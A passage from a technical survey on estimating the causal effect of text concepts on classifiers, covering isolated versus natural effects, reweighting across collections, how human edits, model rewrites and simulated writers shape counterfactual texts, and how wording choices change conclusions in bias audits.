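where $\Pr^{*}$ is the realistic distribution and $\Pr^{U}$ the uniform one. The gap is large only if the effect varies with the other attributes and the two distributions also differ. The presidential candidates illustrate this. Their realistic profiles were just as far from uniform, but gender interacted little with the other attributes, and all the distributions gave similar effects.

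Party, the most obvious attribute, accounted for less than 20% of the gap between the uniform and Democratic results for Congress. The rest was spread over many attributes, so adjusting for party alone wouldn't have been enough. Similarly, a researcher who matches an edited dataset to real complaints only on the share of sarcasm could miss most of a gap.

Hainmueller and colleagues, who introduced this kind of average to political science, recommended the uniform distribution unless there was a strong reason to prefer another. That advice is harder to follow with texts, because wordings, unlike conjoint attributes, have no fixed list of levels.

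### Natural and isolated effects

In a conjoint experiment with independently assigned attributes, male and female candidates have the same mixture of ages, parties and opinions. In ordinary texts, other attributes change along with the one being studied. For example, reviewers who complain about the food also complain more often about the waiter, and a researcher has to decide whether the complaint about the waiter should count towards the effect of the complaint about the food.

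Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, distinguish two effects for this reason. They divide a text into $a$, which is 1 if the text has the attribute of interest and 0 if it doesn't, and everything else, here called $r$. Let $Y(a,r)$ be the average reader's response, or a classifier's score. The natural effect lets the rest of the text follow its usual distribution for each value of the attribute:

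$$\tau_{\text{natural}} = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P(r \mid a=1)}[Y(1,r)] - \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P(r \mid a=0)}[Y(0,r)]$$

The isolated effect uses one distribution, $P^*$, for both values:

$$\tau_{\text{isolated}} = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P^*}[Y(1,r) - Y(0,r)]$$

To see how these differ, suppose a classifier gives reviews the following invented scores.

| | Polite waiter | Rude waiter |
|---|---|---|
| Good food | 0.90 | 0.60 |
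| Bad food | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Effect of bad food | −0.30 | −0.40 |

Half of the reviews report bad food. The waiter is rude in 70% of those and in 30% of the others. Reviews with bad food then score 0.32 on average and reviews with good food 0.81, so the natural effect is −0.49.

The isolated effect depends on $P^*$, and Lin and colleagues name the effects for two choices. The isolated average treatment effect takes $P^*$ to be the distribution of the rest of the text across the whole collection. Half of the waiters are then rude, and the effect is −0.35. The isolated average treatment effect on the treated takes $P^*$ only from texts that have the attribute. In that case 70% of the waiters are rude, and the effect is −0.37. The natural effect is more negative than −0.37 by 0.12, which is how much the score of good-food reviews falls if the share of rude waiters rises from 30% to 70%.

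The natural effect differs from the total effect of bad food, which includes only the changes that bad food causes in the rest of the review. If restaurants with poor kitchens also tend to hire rude waiters, the waiters' rudeness adds to the natural effect even though the food didn't cause it. In the experiment with coloured bars, the difference of 0.21 between the average scores was the natural effect of colour, and the 0.00 from recolouring was its isolated effect.

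The same three researchers chose the natural effect in *TEXT-TRANSPORT*, arguing that optimism without positive emotion is rare and hard to interpret. In the later paper, they wanted to help people decide what to change. For example, machine-written texts with factual errors may also contain inflammatory language, and the natural effect of the errors on readers would then include part of the effect of that language. Someone deciding whether to correct the errors, tone down the language or do both needs the isolated effects. The two choices are compatible, because the natural effect describes texts as they occur and the isolated effect describes the result of changing one attribute.

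When the outcome is a classifier's score, a researcher can measure an isolated effect by editing only one attribute. The direction of the edits determines $P^*$. Changing the food from good to bad in the good-food reviews leaves their waiters unchanged, 30% of them rude, and gives an effect of −0.33. Changing the food from bad to good in the bad-food reviews, and reversing the sign, gives −0.37. Two teams that edited the same collection in opposite directions could therefore report different effects even if both edited perfectly.

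Fixing $P^*$ does not determine how the complaint is worded. The symbol $a=1$ covers both blunt and sarcastic complaints, so $Y(1,r)$ is a single number only if the wording does not matter or $r$ includes it. Including the wording in $r$ can lead to odd comparisons, because if sarcasm belongs to the rest of the text, isolating the concept means comparing a sarcastic complaint with sarcastic praise. It is clearer to state the distributions of the wording and the rest of the text separately.

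### Estimating an isolated effect without editing

When the outcome comes from people who have already read the texts, the researcher has to correct statistically for differences in what else the texts say. In the invented collection, only 30% of the reviews with a polite waiter report bad food. The researcher gives each of those reviews a weight of 1/0.30 and weights every other review by the same rule, so that polite waiters are as common in the bad-food reviews as in the good-food reviews. The weighted averages are 0.40 for bad food and 0.75 for good food, so the isolated effect is −0.35.

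Lin and colleagues combine such weights with a model $\hat g$ that predicts the response from the attribute and a summary of the rest of the text:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[\hat g(1,r_j) - \hat g(0,r_j)\big] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\gamma_i\,\big[Y_i - \hat g(a_i,r_i)\big]$$

The first sum uses the predicted responses, with and without the attribute, for $m$ texts drawn from $P^*$. The second corrects these predictions using the prediction errors on the $n$ observed texts, with each error weighted by $\hat\gamma_i$, which is positive for texts with the attribute and negative for the rest. The estimator is "doubly robust", meaning it is right on average if either the prediction model or the weights are correct.

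Its main weakness is the summary of the text. Lin and colleagues consider consistency the hardest of their assumptions to satisfy, since a summary that leaves out something important no longer determines the response. In the vocabulary of treatment versions, two texts with the same attribute and the same summary can still be different versions. They bound the resulting error:

$$|\text{bias}| \le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D$$

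Here $\sigma^2$ is the average squared prediction error, $\nu^2$ is the average squared weight, and $C_Y$ and $C_D$ are the researcher's assumptions about how much the omitted information would have improved the predictions and the weights. A richer summary usually lowers $\sigma$ but raises $\nu$, because it worsens overlap and makes some weights extreme.

They tested the method on Amazon reviews with artificial counts of "helpful" votes, which they generated from ten categories of words so that they knew the true effects. To estimate the effect of each category, they summarised the rest of the review using two to nine of the other categories. The estimates generally came closer to the truth as they added categories to the summary, though they did not improve between two and about five. In a nonlinear version of the test, the estimate for internet slang began to move away from the truth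 after six categories, because the extra categories made it too easy to predict which reviews contained slang.

A second test used about 5,000 Reddit posts by people who had taken the weight-loss drugs semaglutide or tirzepatide, and compared the estimates with a clinical trial. Almost all the ways of summarising the posts gave an effect in the right direction. But every 95% interval contained both the trial's result and zero, so this is weak evidence that the method works. The test is also less relevant to concept edits because the attribute was the drug a person took, a fact about the writer's life that happens to appear in the text.

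### Reweighting one collection to represent another

Researchers often have texts from one population and want the effect for another. *TEXT-TRANSPORT* addresses this problem for natural effects. In that paper, Lin and colleagues start with a source collection, $R$, in which people read randomly assigned texts. They weight each text by how much more likely it is in the target collection, $T$:

$$\hat\mu(P^T) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P^T(X_i)}{P^R(X_i)}\, Y_i$$

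Doing this separately for texts with and without the attribute, and subtracting, gives the natural effect in the target collection.

We can try it on the lobster. To estimate the forum's effect from complaints on the restaurant site, we give the blunt wording a weight of 0.10/0.50 = 0.2, the mild one 0.33, the severe one 0 and the sarcastic one 0.80/0.05 = 16. The weighted average is +0.025, as it should be. But in a sample of 100 complaints, the five sarcastic ones now carry 80% of the weight. A standard formula that de la Cuesta and colleagues use to plan experiments gives the effective sample size:

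$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{1285} \approx 8$$

A hundred complaints from the restaurant site therefore give an estimate about as precise as eight from the forum would. If the five sarcastic complaints happen to be unusual, the estimate could be far off.

The method fails in the other direction, from the forum to the restaurant site, because nobody on the forum uses the severe wording. No weight can make forum complaints represent the 15% of the restaurant site's complaints that use it. Rescaling the remaining wordings gives −0.28 instead of the correct −0.32, and nothing in the forum's data would reveal the error. Lin and colleagues require that every text that could occur in the target also be possible in the source. They doubt that one could transport an effect from technical manuals to Shakespearean poetry.

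With real texts, the probabilities in the weights are unknown. Lin and colleagues tried two ways of estimating them. In the first, they trained a classifier to tell the two collections apart and used the odds it assigned to a text as the weight. In the second, they gave the language model GPT-3 a description of each collection and compared the probabilities it assigned to the text. As a baseline, they trained a model on the source responses and used it to predict the target responses. The table gives the error in the average response, relative to the spread of responses in the target.

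| Source and target | Baseline | Weights from a classifier | Weights from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews of musical instruments to office supplies | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.035 |
| Sentences meant to be positive to sentences meant to be negative | 0.903 | 0.832 | 0.378 |
| Comments on Reddit to comments on Gab | 0.351 | 0.257 | 0.943 |

The classifier's weights beat the baseline each time, but only slightly on the second task. The classifier's good result on Amazon is also partly due to the design, because Lin and colleagues sorted the reviews into the two collections using known probabilities and used the same probabilities as weights. GPT-3's weights did best on the second task and worst on the third, where the estimate was close to the truth but very unstable. The probability of any particular text is tiny, so small errors in two such probabilities can produce a large error in their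 ratio.

In the Reddit and Gab experiment, Lin and colleagues also examined what affected whether readers considered a comment hateful. Internet slang, expressions of insight and mentions of family had no significant effect in the Reddit comments. After the researchers reweighted these comments to resemble those on Gab, a social network that attracts users whom other sites have blocked, all three made comments seem significantly less hateful. Estimates made directly from the Gab comments agreed with these shifts. Crowdworkers had labelled both collections, so differences in how the two sites' users judge comments can't explain the result.

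Reweighting requires that a text get the same response wherever it appears. This is doubtful for human readers, who may react differently to an insult on a site where insults are common, but a classifier with fixed parameters always meets the requirement. But anyone who can run the classifier on edited texts from the target collection has little need for weights. Reweighting is useful mainly when edits are expensive, for example when a team has paid for 500 checked edits and wants to use them to estimate the effect for customers who write differently.

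### Choosing a distribution for a purpose

A company that wants to know how its classifier behaves in use should sample complaints from the people who will write them. For the lobster review, the effect is then −0.32 on the restaurant site and +0.025 on the forum, and the company will need a new estimate if its customers change how they write. To predict the average scores of incoming reviews that complain about the food, the company should use the natural effect, which also lets the rest of the review vary as it does in practice. The isolated effect is more useful for finding out which attribute the classifier responds to.

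Auditing for discrimination needs at least two distributions. To find out whether a hiring model treats equally qualified men and women differently, an auditor should use the same distribution of experience, education and writing style for both, and signal gender in the ways that real applications do. To find out whether women end up with lower scores, the auditor should leave each group's applications as they are. A model that penalises a writing style more common among women could pass the first test and fail the second. The auditor should also look at subgroups, because effects in opposite directions can cancel out, as they may have in the conjoint experiment.

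When comparing models, using the same distribution for every model matters more than which distribution it is. Suppose a second classifier recognises sarcasm and has effects of −0.30 for the blunt wording, −0.20 for the mild one, −0.40 for the severe one and −0.30 for the sarcastic one.

| Realization distribution | Original classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −0.25 | −0.30 |
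| Restaurant site | −0.32 | −0.285 |
| Forum | +0.025 | −0.29 |

The second classifier responds more strongly to bad food than the first under equal weights, but less strongly under the restaurant site's weights. If two companies tested their models with different edits, they could report different effects even if the models were identical. Sharing a distribution prevents that, but the ranking may still depend on which distribution they choose, so the comparison is worth repeating with a second one before drawing a conclusion.

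Someone searching for the worst case shouldn't average. On the restaurant site, leaving out the sarcastic complaints would change the average effect only from −0.32 to −0.34, so the average barely shows that the classifier misreads them. It is better to try as many accepted wordings as possible and keep the one with the most damaging score, however rare it is. Annotators have to approve the wordings without seeing the scores, since a search for extreme scores will otherwise turn up texts that no longer say the food was bad. How common a wording is matters again when the company decides what to fix first, because a mistake on sarcastic complaints affects 5% of complaints on the restaurant site and 80% on the forum.

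## What human edits, model rewrites and simulated writers sample from

People who test explanations of classifiers hire editors, prompt a language model or search through old reviews, and then score the texts they get. They rarely decide in advance which wordings to include and how often each should appear, so the realization distribution $q$ is whatever the procedure tends to produce. It depends on details such as the editors' instructions and the wording of the prompt, and the full procedure can be reported without a description of $q$ itself.

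| Procedure | How a realization arises | Number per input and concept change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human edit | A crowdworker edits the review towards a stated goal | Usually one | As much of the original text as the worker keeps |
| Model rewrite | A language model follows an instruction to change one concept | One, or an average of ten | The concepts that the prompt says to keep |
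| Match | A search finds a similar text with the new concept value | One, or an average of ten | Whatever the search counts as similar |
| Image decoder | A network draws an image from a numerical code and a concept label | One | The code |
| Simulated writer | A language model writes a text from a set of concept values | One | The writer's persona, the template and the random noise behind the concepts |

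### Editors with a goal

Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB from 2,299 reviews on the restaurant site OpenTable. Crowdworkers who received an edit goal had to write the review that would have resulted if only one aspect of the meal had been different. The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Each original has eight possible goals, two new labels for each of four aspects. The average original received between five and six edits. Some goals have two edits, but a typical concept change in CEBaB has only one, written by one person.

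The worker who edited a CEBaB review hadn't eaten the meal and had only the review to work from. In Abraham and colleagues' toy examples, every edit replaces, adds or deletes a few words and leaves the rest unchanged. The real texts are longer and more complex. If the workers edited them the same way, CEBaB's $q$ puts more weight on short replacements at the point where the original mentioned the food. A diner who had been served terrible lobster might have opened with it and not mentioned the decor.

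The goal of an edit also affects how well it represents the average over possible edits. There are many ways to write that the lobster was bad, but few ways to remove the lobster from the review. A single edit is therefore presumably more representative when the new value is "not mentioned" than when it is "negative".

Five crowdworkers labeled each edited text, and selecting edits by their majority label can narrow the distribution further. If three of the five miss the irony in "Excellent lobster, if you enjoy rubber", the majority label for food will be positive, and a researcher selecting bad-food edits will leave this one out.

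### Rewrites and matches

Gat and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to edit each text by changing a named concept while holding the confounding concepts fixed. The prompt can also list concepts that might change as a consequence. They tried this with no worked examples and with three, and they also trained T5, a much smaller language model, on CEBaB's pairs of originals and human edits. T5 therefore learned to imitate the crowdworkers' $q$, while ChatGPT's $q$ comes from its own training and the prompt. For some reviews, their estimate of CaCE needs two new texts. For example, a review that doesn't mention the food needs one version that praises the food and one that criticizes it.

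Their other approach, matching, selects from about 730 existing texts. Their best search method uses a model they trained to place a text close to its ChatGPT rewrites and to texts with the same values for the confounding concepts, and far from texts that differ in the wrong concept. A match has the advantage that its writer was not trying to preserve another person's sentences, but it may differ from the original in much besides the concept.

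Gat and colleagues graded both approaches by how far their estimated effects were from those of CEBaB's human edits. The table shows this error averaged over five explained models, three distance measures and 24 concept changes.

| Source of the new text | One text | Average over ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
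| Best matching model | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random text with the same predicted values of the other concepts | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random text with the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Averaging over ten random texts gave an error of 0.54, almost as low as the 0.52 from the single text that the best matching model chose. Much of the error from a single match must therefore come from peculiarities of that text, which averaging removes.

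Averaging over more ChatGPT rewrites makes the average more precise without changing what it estimates, because every rewrite is a draw from the same $q$. Averaging over more matches also changes the distribution, because the ten closest matches are a wider group than the single closest one. Gat and colleagues found that lower-ranked matches had larger errors, and that adding matches beyond a certain number made the estimate worse.

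In one test, the human edits themselves were included among the candidates, and the matching model's error fell to 0.09 because it was mostly finding the texts that defined the correct answer. A low error on CEBaB thus means that a method's texts get about the same scores as the crowdworkers' edits. We can't tell from it whether the method would also match the score of a second crowdworker's edit.

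### Generated images and steered text

For images, Goyal and colleagues estimated CaCE with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short numerical code and can rebuild it from the code and a concept label. They used two methods. The first draws a code at random, decodes it with the concept present and with the concept absent, and compares the classifier's scores for the two images, so the estimate averages over images that the network generates from scratch. The second obtains the code from a real image and decodes it with a changed concept label, so the estimate averages over variations on images in a dataset.

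In both cases the code stays fixed, and each label gives one image per code, so a label such as "smiling" produces only one of the possible smiles. Autoencoders of this kind tend to blur together the details that the code leaves out, so the result will probably be a typical smile. If the code still contains traces of the old expression, the decoder may also change the face less than the label suggests.

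Steering offers something similar for text. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, a language model plays a persona, such as a person commenting on a statement at a council meeting, with no restriction on its tone or on whether it agrees. A sparse autoencoder, which translates the model's internal activations into a long list of mostly inactive features, lets the researcher strengthen one feature while the model writes:

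$$z'_\phi = z_\phi + \alpha\,\lVert a \rVert$$

Here $z_\phi$ is the original strength of feature $\phi$, $\lVert a \rVert$ is the overall size of the activations, and $\alpha$ controls how far the researcher shifts the feature. The output is a new comment rather than an edit of an old one. The persona and the statement stay fixed, but other features may change along with the target one.

The same push can have a strong effect on one comment and a weak effect on another, so the paper also measures how strongly the feature appears in the finished text. A researcher who uses this method therefore has to decide whether $q$ refers to all the comments written with a given $\alpha$ or all the comments in which the feature reaches a given strength. The paper also ranks features before using them as treatments. A feature ranks highly if its strength in the text rises in proportion to $\alpha$ and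 the text stays coherent, as judged by another language model. In Gemma-2-9B, features from a middle layer scored 4.20 on average, compared with 1.16 for an early layer and 2.25 for a late one. Because of this ranking, concepts that a model expresses unevenly are less likely to be studied.

Texts can also come from a chain in which each counterfactual is the starting point for the next. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) use such chains to expand a sparse dataset, from which they learn causal graphs of the concepts that three language models rely on. Their procedure is inspired by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of sampling methods that typically propose a small change and then accept or reject it. If a chain includes such a step, the acceptance rule is part of $q$. Suppose 80% of the proposed complaints about the lobster are blunt and 20% are sarcastic, and the rule accepts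 every blunt one but rejects half of the sarcastic ones. Then 89% of the accepted complaints are blunt, and the average effect is −0.34, compared with −0.30 without the rule.

### Simulated writers

For LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues wrote a small causal model for each of three settings: interviews with nurses about workplace violence, medical forum posts and personal statements by job applicants. The causal model first generates the concept values, and GPT-4o then turns them into a text. GPT-4o also receives a persona, with some personal details about the writer, and a template that determines the structure of the text, but not the causal graph.

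One of their published examples is an interview with a nurse called James. In the causal model, a nurse's department depends on gender, race and random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$D = \mathrm{round}(0.5\,G + 0.4\,R + 0.4 + \varepsilon)$$

The result is cut off at 0 and 3. Family practice is 0, intensive care is 1, psychiatry is 2 and emergency is 3. James has $G=1$ for male and $R=0$ for African American, and he works in psychiatry, so his noise term must have been at least 0.6. If it was 0.8, the formula gives 1.7, which rounds to 2. Changing $G$ to 0 and keeping the noise at 0.8 gives 1.2, which rounds to 1. The counterfactual nurse is therefore a woman in intensive care, as in the published example. Her licence stays the same because its formula still rounds to the same value. Drawing new noise could have put her in any of the four departments.

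This procedure follows Pearl's three steps for computing a counterfactual. It recovers the noise behind the original case, changes the chosen concept and recalculates everything that depends on it. GPT-4o then writes a new interview from scratch with the same persona and template. The new interview differs from the original by much more than a minimal edit. In the original, the interviewer greets James by name, and his first answer is about keeping a busy life in balance. The counterfactual nurse has no name, and her first answer is about the intensity of her unit.

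Each test case receives three randomly chosen concept changes, with one new text for each. The texts vary across cases because the personas and templates differ. For the personal statements, Toker and colleagues made 1,235 templates and 990 personas, so any combination of concept values could be written in more than 1.2 million ways. Because the persona and template stay fixed within a case, CaCE in LIBERTy averages over many writers, but each ICaCE is still calculated from a single new text.

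Thirteen annotators checked a sample of the texts and could find or infer 94.2% of the concept values overall, but only 84.7% in the personal statements. Toker and colleagues attribute the lower figure to GPT-4o filtering socially sensitive concepts. Some of these texts would so fail a membership rule based on what readers understand. If a statement doesn't convey the applicant's new race, it can't show how a classifier responds to race, so such failures probably make the measured effects too small.

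### Keeping the writer's randomness or drawing it again

A language model normally computes a probability for each possible next token (roughly, a word) and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Toker and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero so that GPT-4o always picks the most probable token. They argue that a counterfactual has to keep all outside influences the same, and that the randomness of word choice lies outside their causal model, where they can neither record nor control it. They also observe that with the randomness switched on, changing a single concept often produces an entirely new story. As alternatives, they mention averaging over several counterfactuals and using methods that control the sampling.

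The original definition of ICaCE averages over new wordings of the same events. The definition in LIBERTy instead fixes every outside variable, so the writer's randomness has to be held fixed or removed.

Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, defends fresh draws. If a model received prompt $x$ and wrote $y$, what might it have written in response to a different prompt, $x^*$? His answer is to run the model on $x^*$, as often as necessary:

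$$P^*(Y^* = y^* \mid Y=y,\, X=x,\, X^*=x^*) = P(Y=y^* \mid X=x^*)$$

The original output $y$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side. If word choice is truly random, the random draws for one prompt contain no information about what the draws would have been for another.

A computer's random numbers are not truly random, since they come from a formula whose starting value may be something like the current time. Beckers considers treating them as determined in this way but rejects the idea, because the most likely output under another prompt would then depend on whether the program had run on Tuesday or Wednesday, which is irrelevant to what people want to know.

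Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues hold the randomness fixed using the Gumbel-max trick, a way of sampling that makes the noise explicit. For each possible next word $v$, the program draws a random number $g_v$ from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the word's probability, and picks the word with the highest total:

$$\text{next word} = \arg\max_v \big[\log P(v \mid \text{text so far}) + g_v\big]$$

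This picks each word with the right probability. To write the counterfactual, the program changes the prompt and reuses the same numbers $g_v$.

Suppose a simulated diner starts the next sentence with "Honestly" or "Frankly". With good food, each word has probability 0.5. With bad food, "Honestly" has probability 0.6 and "Frankly" 0.4. When the food is changed from good to bad, the Gumbel method always keeps an original "Honestly", because the change makes that word more likely relative to "Frankly". It keeps an original "Frankly" 80% of the time and switches to "Honestly" the other 20%. A fresh draw would give "Honestly" 60% of the time, whichever word the original review had.

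Over many reviews, the Gumbel method also gives "Honestly" 60% of the time, since $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. Both methods also generate whole texts with the same frequencies, so they give the same CaCE and can differ only on individual reviews. The two texts in a pair will usually be more alike under the Gumbel method, but once one word differs, the stored numbers apply to different sentences and the texts can diverge.

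Beckers calls this preference for outputs close to the original a bias, useful for some purposes and harmful for others, and shows that the probabilities alone can't justify it. Suppose writers use an exclamation mark in 30% of reviews after a good meal and 60% after a bad one. At least two mechanisms could produce exactly these rates. In one, every writer who would use an exclamation mark after a good meal would also use one after a bad meal. In the other, no writer would use one after both. If the original review follows a good meal and has an exclamation mark, the bad-meal version certainly has one under the first mechanism and certainly doesn't under the second.

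Fresh draws can give wrong estimates for individual reviews. Suppose that the day of the visit, Monday or Tuesday, has no influence on the words or the score, and that the writer's random phrasing gives half of the reviews a score of 0.70 and the other half 0.50. If the original Monday review scored 0.70, fresh Tuesday drafts average 0.60, so the estimated effect of the day is −0.10. If the original scored 0.50, the estimate is +0.10. These errors cancel in CaCE, but each individual estimate is wrong as a measure of what the day contributed. Reusing the noise gives zero for both reviews. Redrawing the Monday version as well and comparing the two averages also gives zero, but the result no longer refers to the original's wording.

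Setting the temperature to zero avoids the choice but leaves most wordings untested. Suppose a simulated diner who had bad lobster chooses between two complaints in a single step, writing the blunt one with probability 0.6 and the sarcastic one with probability 0.4. At zero temperature the complaint is always blunt and the effect is −0.40. The average over the writer's own probabilities is −0.20. Toker and colleagues are right that their ICaCE is exact, but it is the exact effect for one text. It doesn't measure how much the score would vary across other texts with the same persona, template and concept values, or show whether the most probable wording gets an unusual score. A small change to the prompt, or a new version of GPT-4o, could also produce a different text and a different effect.

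The claim that nobody can record the sampling noise holds for GPT-4o, whose users can't see inside its sampling process, but someone with an open model can store the noise. Averaging over fresh draws needs no special access. A fixed, reproducible reference text is convenient for a benchmark that compares explanation methods, but someone who wants the effect of a concept would learn more from ten texts per case.

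### Whether rewrites succeed by imitating editors

On CEBaB, model rewrites had much lower errors than any form of matching. On LIBERTy, where Toker and colleagues used Google's Gemini to rewrite texts, the average error was higher for rewrites, at 0.55, than for the five matching methods, which ranged from 0.34 to 0.51. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to people and language models both changing as little of the text as possible when they edit. On their account, CEBaB therefore measures how well a model mimics human editing, whereas LIBERTy's reference texts come from a causal process that no editor has seen.

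The CEBaB results fit this explanation, since T5, which had learned directly from human edits, beat the far larger ChatGPT. But the evaluation measures more than mimicry, because the difference in score between a review and a crowdworker's edit is a real causal effect of replacing one text with the other. CEBaB and LIBERTy both measure true effects, but for different realization distributions.

The results from LIBERTy are less clear.

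| | Workplace violence | Disease | Job applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 351 | 311 | 313 |
| Error of rewrites | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Error of matching on general sentence similarity | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Error of matching with a model trained on the task | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Toker and colleagues suggest that imitation works best on short, simple texts like CEBaB's. Within LIBERTy, however, rewrites did best on the longest texts, where they beat matching on general similarity. They also argue that matching has an advantage because its candidates come from the same process as the reference texts. All the matching methods they tested draw candidates this way, but the two that rely on general similarity had average errors of 0.49 and 0.51, only slightly better than the 0.55 for rewrites. Methods that had also learned from labels for the concepts or the outcome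 had larger gains. The general methods were clearly better than rewrites at identifying which of two concept changes had the larger effect, scoring 0.65 and 0.64 out of 1 against 0.49. Drawing texts from the right process therefore seems to help, but it explains only part of the reversal.

Another possible cause is the change of writer. GPT-4o wrote the original texts, the reference counterfactuals and all the candidates for matching, but Gemini wrote the rewrites. Three of the five explained models had been trained on GPT-4o's texts, so they may have reacted to Gemini's style as well as to the changed concept. Having GPT-4o write the rewrites would test this. Asking people to edit LIBERTy's texts would test the original explanation more directly. If that explanation is right, human edits should do about as badly as Gemini's.

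Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on the personal statements with three explained models, which provides some evidence on whether the edits were too small. "Fix All" tells Gemini to keep every other concept the same. "Mediators and Confounders" tells it to keep only the confounders the same and let the change affect the concepts that depend on it, as in LIBERTy's causal model. If rewrites failed because they changed too little, the second prompt should have helped. The preprint's text calls it the best of the four, but the averages in the preprint's table show a lower error for "Fix All", 0.54 against 0.57.

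If the table is correct, the likelier problem is that Gemini lacks information about how far a change should spread. In the formulas for the nurses, with the noise held fixed, a change of gender often isn't enough to move a nurse's licence or department to the next category, so leaving both unchanged may be the safer guess. This explanation agrees with another statement by Toker and colleagues, that the rewrites follow rules of thumb instead of the actual mechanism. It gives little support to the idea that minimal editing itself is to blame.

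All the other experiments used "Mediators and Confounders", so the reported errors for rewrites may be slightly too high. A similar gain of 0.03 would lower the error on the personal statements from 0.52 to 0.49, which is slightly better than matching on general similarity but still much worse than the best method's 0.35.

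## How much realizations disagree, and how many are needed

CEBaB usually has a single edit for each concept change, but in 176 cases it has two edits of the same review with the same goal. Crowdworkers rated every edited review from one to five stars. Both edits had a majority rating in 132 of the pairs, and most of these pairs were at most one star apart. All 176 pairs have average ratings, and most of these differed slightly. Abraham and colleagues conclude that editing adds some noise but has no major impact on the final rating.

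A one-star gap is still large in this benchmark, where changing noise from negative to positive raised BERT's predicted rating by only 0.75 stars on average. The goal was to make an aspect negative, without specifying how negative, so some of the gaps are probably due to some edits being more negative than others.

The ratings also come from people, so they only indirectly bound how much a classifier's scores disagree. Readers who recognize the sarcasm would probably rate the blunt and sarcastic lobster reviews similarly, but the invented classifier scores them 0.20 and 0.70. Two edits that people rate identically can therefore still violate irrelevance. Running the explained models on the 176 pairs would test the disagreement more directly and take little compute.

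### Reworded templates

Studies of social bias score the texts with the model itself. Many use templates, sentences with blanks for a name or a gendered word. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, took templates from earlier benchmarks, reworded them by hand and kept the versions that most of a small group of experts accepted. They then tested RoBERTa, an early language model, on four tasks.

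The sentiment analysis experiment tested whether sentences about men and women received significantly different scores under each template. Of 40 rewordings, 13 led to a different conclusion from the original template. A significant gap in favour of men disappeared in nine cases and reversed in one, and a new significant gap appeared in the other three. A gap can cross the threshold of significance without changing much, so the reversal is stronger evidence of disagreement than the other twelve cases.

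On two other tasks, the size of the effect changed a lot with the wording. In one, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was always "neutral". The share of neutral answers was 0.114 lower for women than for men when the sentences were in the active voice, and 0.175 higher when they were in the passive. In the other, the model filled in a missing word. It associated 22% of positive traits more strongly with men when the template used "is", 67% when it used "was" and 6% when it used "can be described as".

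The gendered words stayed the same in every version, so they certainly expressed the same concept value. The experiment therefore compared the effect of swapping "man" for "woman" in different sentences, not the effect of writing "woman" in different ways. The effect depended on details that most readers would consider unimportant. Seshadri and colleagues allow that their rewordings "need not be semantically equivalent", and "was" does differ slightly in meaning from "is". Even so, a researcher who uses a single template could easily report an effect with the wrong sign for templates in general.

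### Names, statements and dialects

Audits of language models come closer to varying the realization, because an auditor can signal race by stating it or by choosing a name. Whether the two signals express the same concept value depends on what else the question holds fixed.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested three language models on 14.8 million prompts that asked for medical, salary or legal advice. They signalled the user's race and gender with a first name, a stated identity or an earlier conversation with someone from that group. For race, they also rewrote the request in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The correct advice never depended on race or gender.

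For each prompt, they measured how far a cue moved the answer from the one the model gave without any cue. They then correlated these shifts across prompts for cues that signalled the same race. The correlation was about 0.99 between different lists of names, about 0.84 between names and stated identities, and only about 0.49 between AAVE and the other cues. The shifts for Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98 when the type of cue was the same. The type of cue therefore mattered more than the race it signalled, although some of the agreement between the Black and White versions must come from features they share, such as the note that introduces the user's name.

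The direction of the bias changed too. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three tasks, at least two cues implied racial gaps in opposite directions, with 95% intervals that didn't overlap. The same was true of gender. An auditor who used only one cue would have contradicted the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. Names rarely disagreed with the majority, but that may be because the comparison included three lists of names.

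These cues probably don't all express the same concept value. GPT-5.2 inferred that the user was Black from 99.3% of the prompts that stated it, 9% to 36% of those with a name, depending on the list of names, and under 2% of those with an earlier conversation. A model's failure to infer race from a cue is no reason to exclude the cue, since the model being explained shouldn't decide which texts count as realizations of the concept. But few human readers could infer someone's race from a conversation about converting a Cadillac to electric power either. Another model, OLMo2, never inferred that a user was Black from AAVE, yet its answers differed more between AAVE and standard English than any other model's. It may have been responding to the grammar or the vocabulary. The reversals therefore combine differences in wording with differences in what the cues convey.

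Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, signalled a candidate's gender, ethnicity or origin in just two ways, either by stating it in a line added to the top of the CV or through the candidate's name. Each model scored how well the CV fitted a job, from 0 to 100. Two of the models, JEV and Laya, are "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing text. The table shows how much their average scores for other candidates differed from their average scores for North American candidates, with an asterisk for statistically significant differences.

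| Origin | JEV, stated | JEV, name | Laya, stated | Laya, name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | +0.03 | −0.09* | −0.07* | +0.01 |
| Africa | +0.37* | +0.11* | −0.09* | +0.09* |
| Middle East | +0.15* | −0.02 | −0.24* | +0.07* |
| Asia | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.11* | +0.01 |

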